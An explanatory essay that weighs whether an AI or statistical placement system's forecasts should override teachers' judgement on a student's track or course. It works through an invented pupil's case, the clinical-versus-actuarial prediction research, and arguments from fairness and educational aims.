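# Should an AI system's analysis of many past cases override educators' judgement about where to place a student?

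## Student placement decisions and what an AI system adds to them

A placement decision is a school's decision about which track, course level, programme or special provision a student enters. A track is a separate course of schooling at a given level of difficulty, such as vocational or university-preparatory. Teachers, counsellors and specialist teams have traditionally made these decisions from what they know of the child, including things that are not recorded. Schools can now also use a placement system, which is software that recommends a placement for a new student based on records of past students, and its recommendations sometimes differ from the staff's.

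Sam, an invented pupil, is 12 and about to leave primary school. Sam's teacher recommends the lower of two tracks. The placement system recommends the higher one and gives Sam a 70 per cent chance of completing it. That figure comes from the system's case database, which records past students, their placements and their later results, and includes 1,000 pupils with the same scores as Sam.

| Track in which they started | Pupils | Completed the higher track | Share |
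|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Lower | 600 | 60, after moving up | 10% |

The system divides 280 by 400 and leaves out the other 600 pupils. Dividing all 340 completions by all 1,000 pupils would give 34 per cent. That figure is equally correct, but it measures how often pupils with Sam's scores finish the higher track, wherever they began. The group of past students with whom a new student is compared is called the reference class, and changing it can change the forecast for the same child.

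Even then, somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn the 70 per cent into a recommendation. On the same evidence, the system recommends the higher track for Sam if the cut-off is 60 per cent and the lower track if it is 75 per cent. Schools had also chosen the 400 pupils to start in the higher track, so their record may not apply to Sam, and it does not show which track would help Sam more.

### The kinds of decision, and how far schools can undo them

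Sam faces the choice of a secondary track, the largest placement decision in many European systems. More than a million pupils in the European Union choose a track each year on the basis of their teachers' recommendations, according to *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025). Dutch pupils do so at about age 12, and *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) describes their three main options: a six-year university track, a five-year college track and a four-year vocational track. Secondary schools generally cannot place a pupil above the track the primary teacher recommends. Later moves between tracks are still quite common, according to *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* (2023), which compares teachers' decisions with the tracks that pupils attended four years into secondary school.

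Decisions about advanced and remedial courses are smaller and more frequent. In American schools, teachers and counsellors have historically chosen the students for advanced courses, according to *The Effects of An Automatic Notification Tool to Increase Participation* (Austin, Farmer and colleagues, 2026). Students leave these courses easily. *Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) estimated that in Wake County, North Carolina, a third of the pupils still in the faster mathematics sequence dropped back to the ordinary one each year. Moving up is harder, because mathematics courses build on each other. Under the *Middle School Mathematics Placement Guidelines 2025-2026*, whose links lead to Wake County's school website, a pupil can move from ordinary sixth-grade mathematics to the faster seventh-grade course. A year later, a pupil in the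 ordinary seventh-grade course would have to skip a whole course to catch up, which requires either a top test score or a special acceleration procedure.

Gifted programmes often start earlier. Under the North Carolina statute *Advanced courses in mathematics*, a child in grades three to five who reaches the highest level on the end-of-year mathematics test must receive the district's approved advanced provision for gifted students, if the district offers it. The child can leave only with a parent's written consent.

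In US special education, a team that includes the parents decides where a student is placed. The team also writes the student's individualized education program (IEP), the plan US law requires for each student who receives special education, and must review it at least once a year. Some teachers use AI tools to help draft IEPs, which is a different task from choosing where a child will learn. The teacher and the principal usually decide whether a child repeats a year, although some US states tie that decision to a reading test. Having a child repeat a year is probably the hardest of these decisions to reverse, because the child's classmates have moved on by the time anyone regrets it.

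### From past records to a recommendation

Counting worked for Sam because 1,000 past pupils matched. Matches run out quickly when a school uses more than a couple of facts. Ten bands of test score, ten bands of grades and five bands of attendance make 500 combinations, so 1,000 pupils spread evenly across them would leave two in each. Builders of placement systems therefore usually fit a formula to all the records at once, giving each fact a weight.

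In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) describe in unusual detail how they built placement systems for seven community colleges in New York State, where new students start in either a college-level or a remedial course. The students were not children, and the systems were meant to improve on a commercial placement test, ACCUPLACER, rather than on teachers' judgement.

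College staff first defined success as a grade of C or better in the first college-level course. Someone has to define success for any placement system, and this is much harder for school tracks. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* reports no consensus on what track advice should aim at. A system built to predict completion of the higher track will count a pupil who barely passes and is unhappy as a success.

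Some colleges kept high school transcripts only as images, so the team had the data entered by hand. The team could base its estimates only on students who had gone straight into the college-level course, because nobody knows what grade the others would have earned there. That missing grade is an unseen outcome, the result a student would have had in the placement they did not get.

The researchers then fitted an equation for each college and subject. In simplified form it reads:

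predicted chance of success = a + b × (high school grade average) + c × (placement test score) + weights for other facts

The other facts included the years since the student left school and the type of diploma. Fitting the equation means finding the weights that bring its predictions closest to what happened to past students. With invented weights of −0.30 for a, 0.20 for b and 0.005 for c, and ignoring the other facts, a student with a grade average of 3.0 and a test score of 60 has a predicted chance of −0.30 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.60, or 60 per cent.

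To check the equations, the team tested them on the most recent year of records, which had not been used to set the weights. Among students in the college-level courses, placement test scores typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 per cent in mathematics. High school grades typically explained a further 10 per cent in each subject. Bergman and his co-authors call the combination "no panacea".

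Teaching staff set the cut-offs. Each college received a spreadsheet showing the likely results of different choices. In one simplified example, the existing test placed 30 per cent of students in college-level mathematics, and half of them passed. A cut-off that admitted students with at least a 45 per cent chance of passing would place 40 per cent there, and 60 per cent of them would pass, because most would be above the minimum. Staff chose cut-offs that kept pass rates the same, which generally meant letting more students in. A college more concerned with avoiding failures could have used the same equation with a stricter cut-off.

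Finally, the researchers installed the placement rules in the colleges' existing software. That software could handle little beyond simple logical rules, so they used a linear equation rather than a more complicated model. The computer could then produce a placement as soon as a student finished the test.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works differently. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text, and it composes an answer to whatever the user types. A teacher who describes Sam to a chatbot may get a sensible paragraph and even a percentage, but that percentage may not be based on 400 pupils or on any case database. The answer may also change with the wording of the request, whereas a fixed equation returns the same result for the same facts. EdSurge's *Can AI Help Students Navigate the Career Chaos It's Creating?* (2026) gives an example from career guidance.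 A high school student in North Carolina asked a general-purpose chatbot which colleges were strong in dermatology, and it steered her towards a university near a beach.

A school can combine the two by connecting a language model to its own records. The model can then look up or calculate the 280 out of 400 and explain it in ordinary language. The forecast is only as good as the records and the calculation, however clear the explanation is. Before giving any weight to a system's recommendation, a school would want to know which past students it is based on and what counted as success for them.

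### Degrees of authority

How much a system changes a placement decision also depends on what educators are free to do after seeing its output. They may have full authority over the decision, partial authority, or none.

| Degree of authority | What happens to Sam |
|---|---|
| Information | The teacher sees the 70 per cent, with no recommendation attached, and decides. |
| Advice | The system recommends the higher track. The teacher may ignore it without giving a reason. |
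| Second opinion | The teacher records a recommendation before seeing the system's. Because the two differ, the school looks at Sam's case again. |
| Default with exceptions | Sam enters the higher track unless the educators give a reason to depart from the recommendation. |
| Binding decision | Sam enters the higher track whatever the educators think. |

Advice and a second opinion may contain the same words but differ in when the teacher reads them. A teacher who reads "70 per cent" before thinking about Sam cannot then form a view independent of it.

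An AI system overrides educators when its recommendation takes effect despite their disagreement. If its recommendations are binding, this happens whenever they disagree with it. If its recommendations are defaults, it happens only when the educators have no reason that the rule accepts or the rule gives them no way to object. The lack of a way to object is easy to miss in a document that appears to allow exceptions.

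### What schools use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI use that schools report is at the lower end of this scale and does not concern placement. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, describes American districts that buy tools to flag struggling students, track attendance and raise reading scores. Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to keep a human "in the loop" when they use AI for grading or discipline. CRPE (2026), a research centre on public education, followed up four school systems that adopted AI early and describes uses such as linking lessons to career pathways and tracking skills like collaboration. In South Africa, the head of a company that sells school software used the phrase "AI flags, humans decide" to describe drop-out warnings in TimesLIVE's *School drop-outs* (2026). This is a vendor's account of how schools should use such tools, and it does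 not show how schools actually use them.

Software also gives course advice on a larger scale, and it can be very simple. Austin and colleagues tested a tool in a trial with 110 American high schools. It notified students, parents and counsellors when a student's test score or course grade passed a fixed threshold, and suggested up to two advanced courses in each subject. The tool did not significantly change the courses students took in the following year, but it raised the share planning an advanced course for the year after by 22 to 24 percentage points.

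Austin and colleagues count at least eight US states that have adopted automatic enrolment since 2018. Under this policy, a student who reaches a set score enters the advanced course unless the parents opt out. North Carolina's statute is strict, giving educators no power to remove a qualifying student, but districts do not all apply it as strictly as it is written. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Advanced Courses in Mathematics* (2025) reports that 92 per cent of the 70,763 students who qualified in grades six to twelve were in an advanced course in 2025–26, while two districts placed fewer than 15 per cent of theirs. The state cannot yet tell how many of the students who qualified but were not enrolled had parents who opted out.

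These laws bind educators to a test score without using a placement system. The same is true of Mabry Middle School's *Placement Criteria for Advanced Content Courses*, a list of minimum grades and scores for 2026–27. Another school's *Course Placement Guidelines for Rising 6th Graders*, for the same year, are a little closer to such a system. Their criteria rest on "historical data", and counsellors may adjust the result if another course suits the child better.

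Wake County comes closest to having a placement system that limits educators. Since 2010–11 it has used a forecast from the software company SAS, whose statistical model turns a pupil's past test scores into a probability of success in first-year algebra. The company does not publish the model. Initially, a probability of 70 per cent or more earned a recommendation for the faster sequence, and about four pupils in five reached that threshold. The rule only partly determined placement at first. In the first two year groups, Dougherty and colleagues found that reaching the threshold raised a borderline pupil's chance of entering the faster course from 12 per cent to about 36 per cent. Most departures from the rule came from students and families who opted out, and fewer than one in twenty came from schools that did not follow it.

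Under the 2025–26 guidelines, the 70 per cent forecast is one of several routes into the faster sixth-grade and seventh-grade courses, and a pupil without it can still get in with a good test result. A teacher may request a higher placement than the guidelines give, but only a parent may request a lower one, and the principal must approve either request. A teacher who thought that a pupil in Sam's position belonged in the slower course would therefore have to persuade the parents to request it. The forecast comes close to overriding that teacher's judgement, although the parents and the principal can together still reverse the placement. The forecast comes from a conventional statistical model, however, not a language model.

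No known published account describes a school that in 2025 or 2026 lets an AI system bind its educators on an individual child's placement, though such a school may exist. In the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), J.B. Branch says that AI tools now influence placement in schools and complains that many of the tools are opaque. He wants schools to use them to support decisions, not make them. The New York colleges went further than any of these schools between 2016 and 2018, when their software placed students automatically. But the software replaced a test score, and there was no educator's recommendation to override.

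## The case for letting the system's analysis prevail

The argument that a calculation should prevail over professional judgement is much older than placement systems. The American psychologist Paul Meehl set it out in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, after reviewing about 20 studies that compared the two. Robyn Dawes applied it to university admissions, and Nathan Kuncel and his colleagues later gathered the evidence on students and employees. By their reasoning, Sam should enter the higher track even though the teacher recommended the lower one.

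The dispute is about how to combine facts, whichever facts are used. In holistic judgement, a person weighs them mentally, perhaps after meeting with colleagues. Mechanical combination applies the same formula to every student. The formula can still include what teachers notice. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) explains that an interviewer's impression can count alongside test scores once someone scores it as a number. Sam's teacher might rate Sam's persistence from 1 to 5, and the formula would then combine that rating with the other facts.

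Grove and Meehl (1996) argue in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that people are bad at adding up. They compare the task to a supermarket checkout, where nobody wants the cashier to look over the shopping and estimate the bill. They also reject the suggestion that professionals can use both an equation and their own judgement. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

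Grove and Meehl also make the argument on moral grounds. Someone who cares about a person wants the decision most likely to be good for that person, so they should use the method that is right more often, even if a conversation feels more humane. Grove and Meehl answer the objection that every individual is unique with the example of a patient facing an operation. The patient would ask how often it succeeds, and would not be satisfied with a doctor who replied that no two patients are alike. This is a good answer to a teacher who rejects statistics altogether, but a weaker one to a teacher who says that Sam differs from the 400 pupils in some particular way. That teacher is questioning whether those pupils are the right reference class for Sam, and Grove and Meehl accept that choosing a reference class is a real problem.

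### Experience without results

Suppose Sam's teacher has 25 pupils leaving primary school each year. After 20 years, the teacher has recommended tracks for 500 pupils, while the case database contains 1,000 who had the same scores as Sam. The database also records how each of those 1,000 pupils did. The teacher may hear about only a few former pupils, because they finish secondary school years later and somewhere else.

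Practice improves judgement only under certain conditions. Meijer and colleagues take two from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein: the available signs must predict the outcome well, and the person must have a chance to learn from results. Meijer and colleagues describe feedback in hiring as often "absent, delayed, and incomplete", which seems true of track recommendations too.

Better feedback might not make educators as accurate as the system. Grove and Meehl cite a 1965 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had people make diagnoses from personality questionnaire results and told them immediately whether each was correct. After 861 attempts, they still did much worse than an equation that gave four scores equal weight. But reading questionnaire results is a narrower task than teaching a child for a year, and it offers fewer chances to notice something the scores miss.

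### Consistency and the lens model

A person can also give the same fact more weight for one child than for another. Suppose a teacher marks classwork and a test out of ten, intends to count them equally, and recommends the higher track to pupils who average above 6.5. In practice, the weight the teacher gives each mark changes with whatever is on the teacher's mind.

| Pupil | Classwork | Test | Weight given to classwork | Teacher's overall score | Score with equal weights |
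|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 8 | 6 | 20% | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Noah | 8 | 6 | 80% | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Lena | 6 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Mia | 6 | 8 | 20% | 7.6 | 7.0 |

Sam and Noah have identical marks, but only Noah gets the higher track. The teacher's weights average 50 per cent each across the four pupils. A formula using those averages would give every pupil 7.0 and recommend the higher track for all of them. The teacher's lower score for Sam would be reasonable if the teacher knew something else about Sam. If the score was lower only because the teacher had been marking tests that morning, it is an error, and the formula removes it.

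The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, separates these two possibilities. Its three parts are the cues (the facts available), the judgement and the outcome. The judge sees the future outcome only through the cues, as if through a lens. Researchers fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another, a model of the judge, that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues.

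Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, use the lens model to explain why people predict less accurately than formulas. The model contains four quantities, all of them correlations. A correlation is 0 when two things have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The values below are invented.

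| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How closely the best formula's predictions follow the outcome | 0.60 |
| Consistency | How closely the teacher's judgements follow the model of the teacher | 0.80 |
| Match | How closely the two formulas agree with each other | 0.90 |
| Extra insight | Whether the teacher's departures from the model go in the same direction as the best formula's errors | 0 |

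The correlation between the teacher's judgements and the outcome is then:

accuracy = match × predictability × consistency + extra insight × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

Without extra insight, the teacher's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.43. The model of the teacher uses the teacher's weights, including any poor ones, but applies them the same way every time, so its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54. The best formula reaches 0.60.

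Extra insight can reverse the result. With the same values, the two square roots multiply to 0.48, so the teacher predicts better than the model once extra insight exceeds about 0.23, and better than the best formula once it exceeds 0.35. The case for the formula therefore depends on extra insight being small. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, which found that extra insight is typically zero or very small. A teacher who has spent a year with a child might have more than the judges in the studies reviewed.

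Goldberg demonstrated the effect in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who used questionnaire results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and all 29 formulas predicted the psychiatric diagnosis better than the clinicians they copied. Grove and Meehl report that the advantage is small but has held up in 15 studies. They also mention Dawes and Bernard Corrigan's finding that randomly chosen weights predict as well as weights copied from a judge, so the gain seems to come more from applying the weights consistently than from any expertise the formula has captured.

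Adding up scores with equal weights is useful to a school with few records. Meijer and colleagues say it often works almost as well as fitting a formula, especially with fewer than about 200 past cases. Each score must be positively related to the outcome, and equal weighting can be a poor choice when there is one strong predictor among several weak ones. The weights can still change individual outcomes. In their example of five job candidates, counting the ability test and the interview double makes the third and fourth candidates swap places. Two children near a cut-off could swap tracks in the same way.

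### What the comparisons found

In an early study, published in 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of an equation. According to Grove and Meehl, the equation used only a college aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus an interviewer's notes, further test results, personality and vocational interest scores, and an eight-page form about such things as hobbies and books at home. They also interviewed each student before classes began.

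Kuncel and colleagues report that in a group of 89 students, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with grades, and the counsellors' had 0.69. In a group of 73, the correlations were 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. Grove and Meehl report that the two methods did about equally well for women, but that for men the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades, which matches the difference in the group of 73 (0.45² − 0.35² = 0.08).

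Kuncel and colleagues list the interviews and personality scores among the equation's inputs, but Grove and Meehl say it used only two facts. If Grove and Meehl are right, the counsellors gained no advantage from all their additional information.

Grove later pooled 136 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing research, which he and four colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies covered subjects as different as medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training and business failures. By Grove and Meehl's summary, formulas did clearly better than people in 64 studies, people did clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as the one between 60 and 50 per cent correct.

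The formula never had more information than the people, and in most studies it had less. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how people compared with the formula. The eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common, so they do not show a type of decision that people make better than a formula.

Grove and Meehl think that when a formula and human judgement are equally accurate, it is fair to count the tie in the formula's favour, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference about a patient at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. This argument is less persuasive in a school, where the staff would probably discuss Sam anyway. If a formula is only as accurate as a teacher, the school can't cite accuracy as a reason to overrule the teacher.

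Kuncel and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis is closer to placement because it covers only education and work. They found 25 samples in which a formula and people had predicted the same kind of outcome, using the same information as far as possible. The table shows the average correlations between predictions and actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula, weights refined over time | Formula, original weights reused | Holistic judgement |
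|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The formula has two columns because a fitted formula partly reflects chance patterns in the records used to build it, so it predicts less well for new people. Kuncel and colleagues treat the two estimates as upper and lower limits. The formula has a clear advantage on grades at either limit.

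The other academic outcomes were faculty evaluations, comprehensive examinations and degree completion, and for these the formula has almost no advantage. That result is based on holistic predictions for only 161 students, 38 of them from a 1964 study of graduate school in which faculty ratings predicted better than the formula, by 0.74 to 0.54. Without that study, the holistic average would fall to 0.38, while the average for the formulas would stay at about 0.47. The holistic average is weak evidence for either side because one small study can change it so much. These outcomes are also the most relevant ones for Sam, because completing a track is more like completing a degree than earning a particular grade average.

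All nine education samples come from studies published between 1943 and 1972, and most of the students were in college or graduate school. The people making the predictions included counsellors, an admissions committee and psychology graduates, who usually know a student from a file or an interview. The formulas were simple, mostly weighted sums of test scores, grades and a few other facts. The results can be correct and still provide little evidence about a primary teacher who has taught the child every day for a year.

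Grove and Meehl argue that formulas have done well in so many fields that anyone who expects a different result in a new one should name that field and compare formulas with human judgement there. This is reasonable, and the breadth of the evidence makes it likely that a formula would combine a child's marks and test scores at least as well as a teacher would. But a school that overrides its teachers is also assuming that they know nothing else of much predictive value, and it should be just as willing to test that assumption.

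### From better prediction to override

Kuncel and colleagues' average correlations for grades indicate roughly how much an override might achieve. Suppose a college wants to predict which of 100 students will finish in the top half of their year. If predictions and grades both follow a bell curve, the formula, with a correlation of 0.58, would put about 70 students in the correct half, and the educators, with a correlation of 0.48, would put about 66. If the two disagreed about 20 students, the formula would be right on about 12 of them and the educators on about 8.

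Overriding the educators in all 20 cases therefore produces four more correct predictions than deferring to them, but eight students get a wrong prediction that the educators would have avoided. Grove and Meehl would accept that trade. They complain that professionals remember the cases in which they would have corrected the formula and forget those in which they would have introduced a mistake. Four more correct predictions per 100 students, which would amount to 40,000 in a million, is a worthwhile gain if overriding the educators does no other harm.

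The gain could be larger if educators recognised some of the eight in advance. A rule that let them depart from the formula only in those cases would do better than either method alone. The averages in the two meta-analyses compare formulas with people and do not test such a rule. Grove and Meehl would allow departures for a rare and decisive fact, known as a broken-leg case, but they want a high threshold. Kuncel and colleagues do not recommend that formulas replace people everywhere. They call for methods that combine the two, largely because they doubt that professionals would accept a purely mechanical rule.

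When professionals object that they want to change what happens to people, not just forecast it, Grove and Meehl reply that choosing an intervention already involves predicting its effects. They are right, but this means the school needs a forecast for Sam in each of the two tracks, and a formula can predict grades accurately without providing that comparison.

The case is also stronger for some AI systems than for others. A placement system built on a fixed equation, like those at the New York colleges, has the consistency that gives formulas their advantage. A chatbot whose answer changes with the wording of the question lacks that consistency, unless it only reports the result of such an equation. Kuncel and colleagues' search for studies ended in 2008, before schools had chatbots. Grove and Meehl warned in 1996 that an interpretation printed by a computer is not necessarily a statistical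 prediction.

Consistency also has a disadvantage, because a formula that gives too much weight to tests affects every child in the district, while a teacher who does so affects one class a year. Meijer and colleagues point out that explicit rules make such errors easier to find and correct, because people can see how a decision was made and compare it with the results. Grove and Meehl suggest having a trainee or a clerk keep a tally of correct and incorrect predictions for a couple of years. In Wake County, where SAS does not publish its model, outsiders could keep that tally if they had the records, but they could not inspect the model's weights.

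## The case for leaving the decision to educators

Sam's teacher could accept everything Grove and Meehl report about formulas and still object to letting an AI system override educators. The teacher may know things about Sam that the case database does not contain. It may also seem unfair to decide Sam's schooling by the results of 400 other children. And choosing a track partly means deciding what Sam's schooling is for, which a forecast of whether Sam will complete the track cannot do. People often combine these objections, but any one of them could succeed even if the others fail, and each would leave educators with a different amount of authority.

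### What the teacher knows

After teaching Sam for a year, a teacher knows how Sam takes a bad mark, which friends help and which distract, whether anyone at home can help with homework, and that Sam's parents separated in the spring. Few schools record this in a form a placement system could use.

Some of this knowledge adds less to a forecast than it seems to. If Sam gives up easily, that has probably lowered Sam's marks already, and the 400 past pupils with the same scores will have included others who gave up easily. A teacher who lowers the 70 per cent for lack of persistence may be counting the same weakness twice. Knowledge of recent events can add more. If Sam sat the test in the week of the separation, the score probably understates what Sam can do, and pupils who scored higher are a better comparison.

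Meehl accepted that some facts justify setting a formula aside. In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a certain night. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone sensible abandons the equation. Broken-leg cases take their name from this example. Collecting more records does not easily make up for a fact's rarity. If only three of 1,000 past pupils had a particular illness, their results are too few to show how much weight the illness deserves.

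Meehl nevertheless answered the question in his title with "very seldom", at least where a formula exists. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to ignore a forecast, because anyone can check it and it all but rules out a trip to the cinema. A teacher's impression that Sam is "not ready" is neither as easy to check nor as decisive. In a 1989 article with Dawes and the psychologist David Faust, Meehl argued that professionals who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions.

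The damage is easy to work out. Suppose a system forecasts whether each of 100 pupils will complete the higher track and is right about 70 of them, and teachers reverse 20 of the 100 forecasts.

| Pupils whose forecast the teachers reverse | Number | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real broken-leg cases | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary pupils | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 12 |

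The number of correct forecasts falls from 70 to 66. It would have risen to 73 if the teachers had reversed only the three forecasts they were right to reverse. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, reversing forecasts helps only when teachers are right about more than half of the ones they reverse, so they can have excellent reasons in a few cases and still do harm overall.

It is less clear that findings about clinicians apply to teachers. Aegisdottir (2006) analysed 67 studies from 56 years of research and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinical judgement, by 13 per cent in the most stringent sample. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the setting where people gathered the information, and how much information the clinicians and the formulas had, so it may differ for teachers. Sarbin's comparison with college counsellors suggests that more information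 does not always help.

The online research notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* contrasts these studies of people against formulas with experiments in which people judge well under natural conditions, using quick rules suited to the problems they usually meet. One possible explanation it discusses is that the studies do not reflect those conditions.

Teachers can check some of their judgements quickly in the classroom. A teacher who suspects that Sam has stopped following fractions can ask a question and find out within a minute. But a teacher who predicts how Sam will cope with a six-year course rarely learns whether the prediction was right. It therefore makes sense to trust teachers more about how Sam is doing now than about what that will mean several years later.

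This strongly supports letting Sam's teacher stop an override by pointing to a specific, checkable fact that the system lacks. It gives much weaker support to leaving every placement decision to educators, since most pupils' cases involve no such fact.

### Judging Sam by other children

Even if the teacher knows nothing useful that the system lacks, people can still object that the system is unfair. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes in his 1954 book, objected to reasoning that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Allport was right that the 80 per cent describes a group, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the boy, and ignoring the group figure does not show whether he will reoffend.

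The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), separates two complaints that people express in the same words. One is that a rule is too crude. The owner of a safe dog may object to a rule against its whole breed for this reason, and a more detailed assessment would satisfy that owner. The other complaint is that a decision showed no respect for someone as a person. More data can help make a rule less crude, but it doesn't necessarily make a decision respectful.

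*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) quotes a definition by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, on which one person treats another as an individual if, and only if, the treatment takes account of all relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". On this definition, a school that ignores what Sam's teacher knows fails to treat Sam as an individual, and so does a teacher who refuses to look at the results of the 400 pupils. The definition supports using both the teacher's knowledge and the pupils' results, but it does not settle who should make the final decision.

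Eidelson's own account, first published in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), depends on autonomy, a person's ability to make choices and shape a life through them. Its "character condition" requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to evidence of how that person has shaped his or her own life, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Its "agency condition" requires predictions about people's choices to leave room for them to choose differently. Eidelson gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant because of a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation, and so ignores what the applicant did to change.

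He does not object to statistics about groups as such, but he thinks respect also requires considering information about a person's choices. For Sam, that information might be a year of voluntary extra mathematics that has not yet affected the test scores. A system that never receives this evidence cannot consider it. But the evidence favours the higher track, so a teacher who recommended the lower one without considering it would also fail to show Sam respect.

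Applying this account to Sam, who is 12, takes some care because Eidelson's examples mostly involve adults, and he treats autonomy partly as something people achieve through successive choices. Parents and schools have made many of the choices in Sam's record. Sam's age is therefore a reason for both teachers and AI systems to be more cautious about treating past behaviour as settled character, and for schools to leave later moves between tracks open.

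Beeghly doubts that either account can explain when judging people by their group is wrong. She points out that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition could apply even to a cup. Someone who fails to use all the available information about a cup wrongs nobody, so the definition needs a further theory of why people deserve such attention. Both accounts also excuse anyone who could not reasonably have obtained better information. In her example, a bigot on a passing bus judges a group of gay protesters by a vicious stereotype and has no chance to learn about them. His judgement is plainly wrong, yet he may meet the requirements of both accounts.

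Beeghly also argues that impersonal treatment can be fair. She replaces her students' names with numbers when she marks their work so that she does not respond to them as people she knows. A placement system appeals for a similar reason to a family who think that the teacher dislikes their child. She concludes that the complaint about failing to treat people as individuals should keep only a limited role. She is writing about stereotyping, not school placement, but her point about cost applies directly. A district might find it expensive to interview 10,000 pupils, but asking Sam's teacher, who has already spent a year with Sam, costs very little.

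Teachers also generalise. When Sam's teacher says that children like Sam struggle in the higher track, the teacher is comparing Sam with remembered pupils. The book chapter *Differences That Make a Difference* describes such profiling as a universal feature of human thought, whether people do it by intuition or with data mining. The system's 400 pupils can at least be counted, while the teacher may remember six, perhaps including the two who failed most painfully. Both the system and the teacher may repeat past biases.

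A family may feel insulted when a school tells them that a computer has placed their child. Eidelson distinguishes treatment that is disrespectful in itself from treatment that is disrespectful because of what people take it to mean. Writing about the use of race by American public bodies, he suggests that when only the social meaning causes the harm, changing that meaning may be better than abandoning a useful practice. A school could try something similar by explaining the system's forecast at a meeting and asking the family what it leaves out, but this would not help if the staff had no power to act on the answer.

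Fairness to the individual is therefore a good argument against binding decisions that ignore relevant evidence about the child's own conduct. It does not show that the educator must decide, because a system that considers Sam's recent effort could treat Sam more fairly than a teacher who has overlooked it.

### What the placement is for

Even if a placement system never made a mistake and accounted for every relevant fact about a student, the school and family would still have to decide which future is better. For example, the system might forecast that Sam would complete the higher track, but only by studying most evenings and giving up the brass band. In the lower track, Sam would finish comfortably and enjoy training as a carpenter.

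Gert Biesta, a philosopher of education, made a similar argument about research on teaching in *Why “what works” won't work* (2007). He criticises evidence-based practice, the idea that research on which methods are effective should guide what teachers do. He argues that it narrows decisions to questions of effectiveness and gives people fewer opportunities to take part in making them. A method can only be effective at achieving a particular goal, and people disagree about what education should achieve. He describes education as a moral and political practice that needs continuing democratic debate.

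One of his examples shows why evidence about results cannot settle such a decision. If home life in the early years strongly affects success at school, then the most effective policy might be to take young children from their parents and raise them in an ideal environment. Most societies would reject that policy even if they accepted the evidence.

Biesta also rejects the comparison with medicine that supporters of evidence-based education often make. Teachers, parents and pupils often disagree about what counts as a good result, whereas a doctor and a patient with a broken arm usually agree. Teaching also has no effect unless pupils interpret and respond to it. His follow-up article, *Why ‘What Works’ Still Won't Work* (2010), proposes "value-based education", in which people consider evidence in the light of what they want education to achieve. He says he wants to give educators arguments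 for resisting unwarranted interventions in their work. He was criticising education research and policy, and neither article is a study of placement systems, but a system that recommends whichever track a child is likely to complete also leaves open whether completion is the right goal.

Tone Kvernbekk, another philosopher of education, gives evidence a larger role. Her conference paper *Evidence-Based Practice* (2014) treats the prediction that something will work in a particular place as the conclusion of an argument. Research supplies one premise, and other premises have to come from local facts. For Sam, the argument might look like this:

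1. Of the past pupils with Sam's scores who started in the higher track, 70 per cent completed it.
2. Sam resembles those pupils in the ways that matter.
3. The secondary school still gives its pupils the support that those pupils had.
4. Sam therefore has about a 70 per cent chance of completing the higher track.
5. A 70 per cent chance of completing it is worth more to Sam than what the lower track offers.
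6. Sam should therefore enter the higher track.

Each disagreement is about a particular statement in the argument. A broken leg would make the second statement false, and the closure of the school's homework club might make the third false. Biesta's objection concerns the fifth, which no case database can establish.

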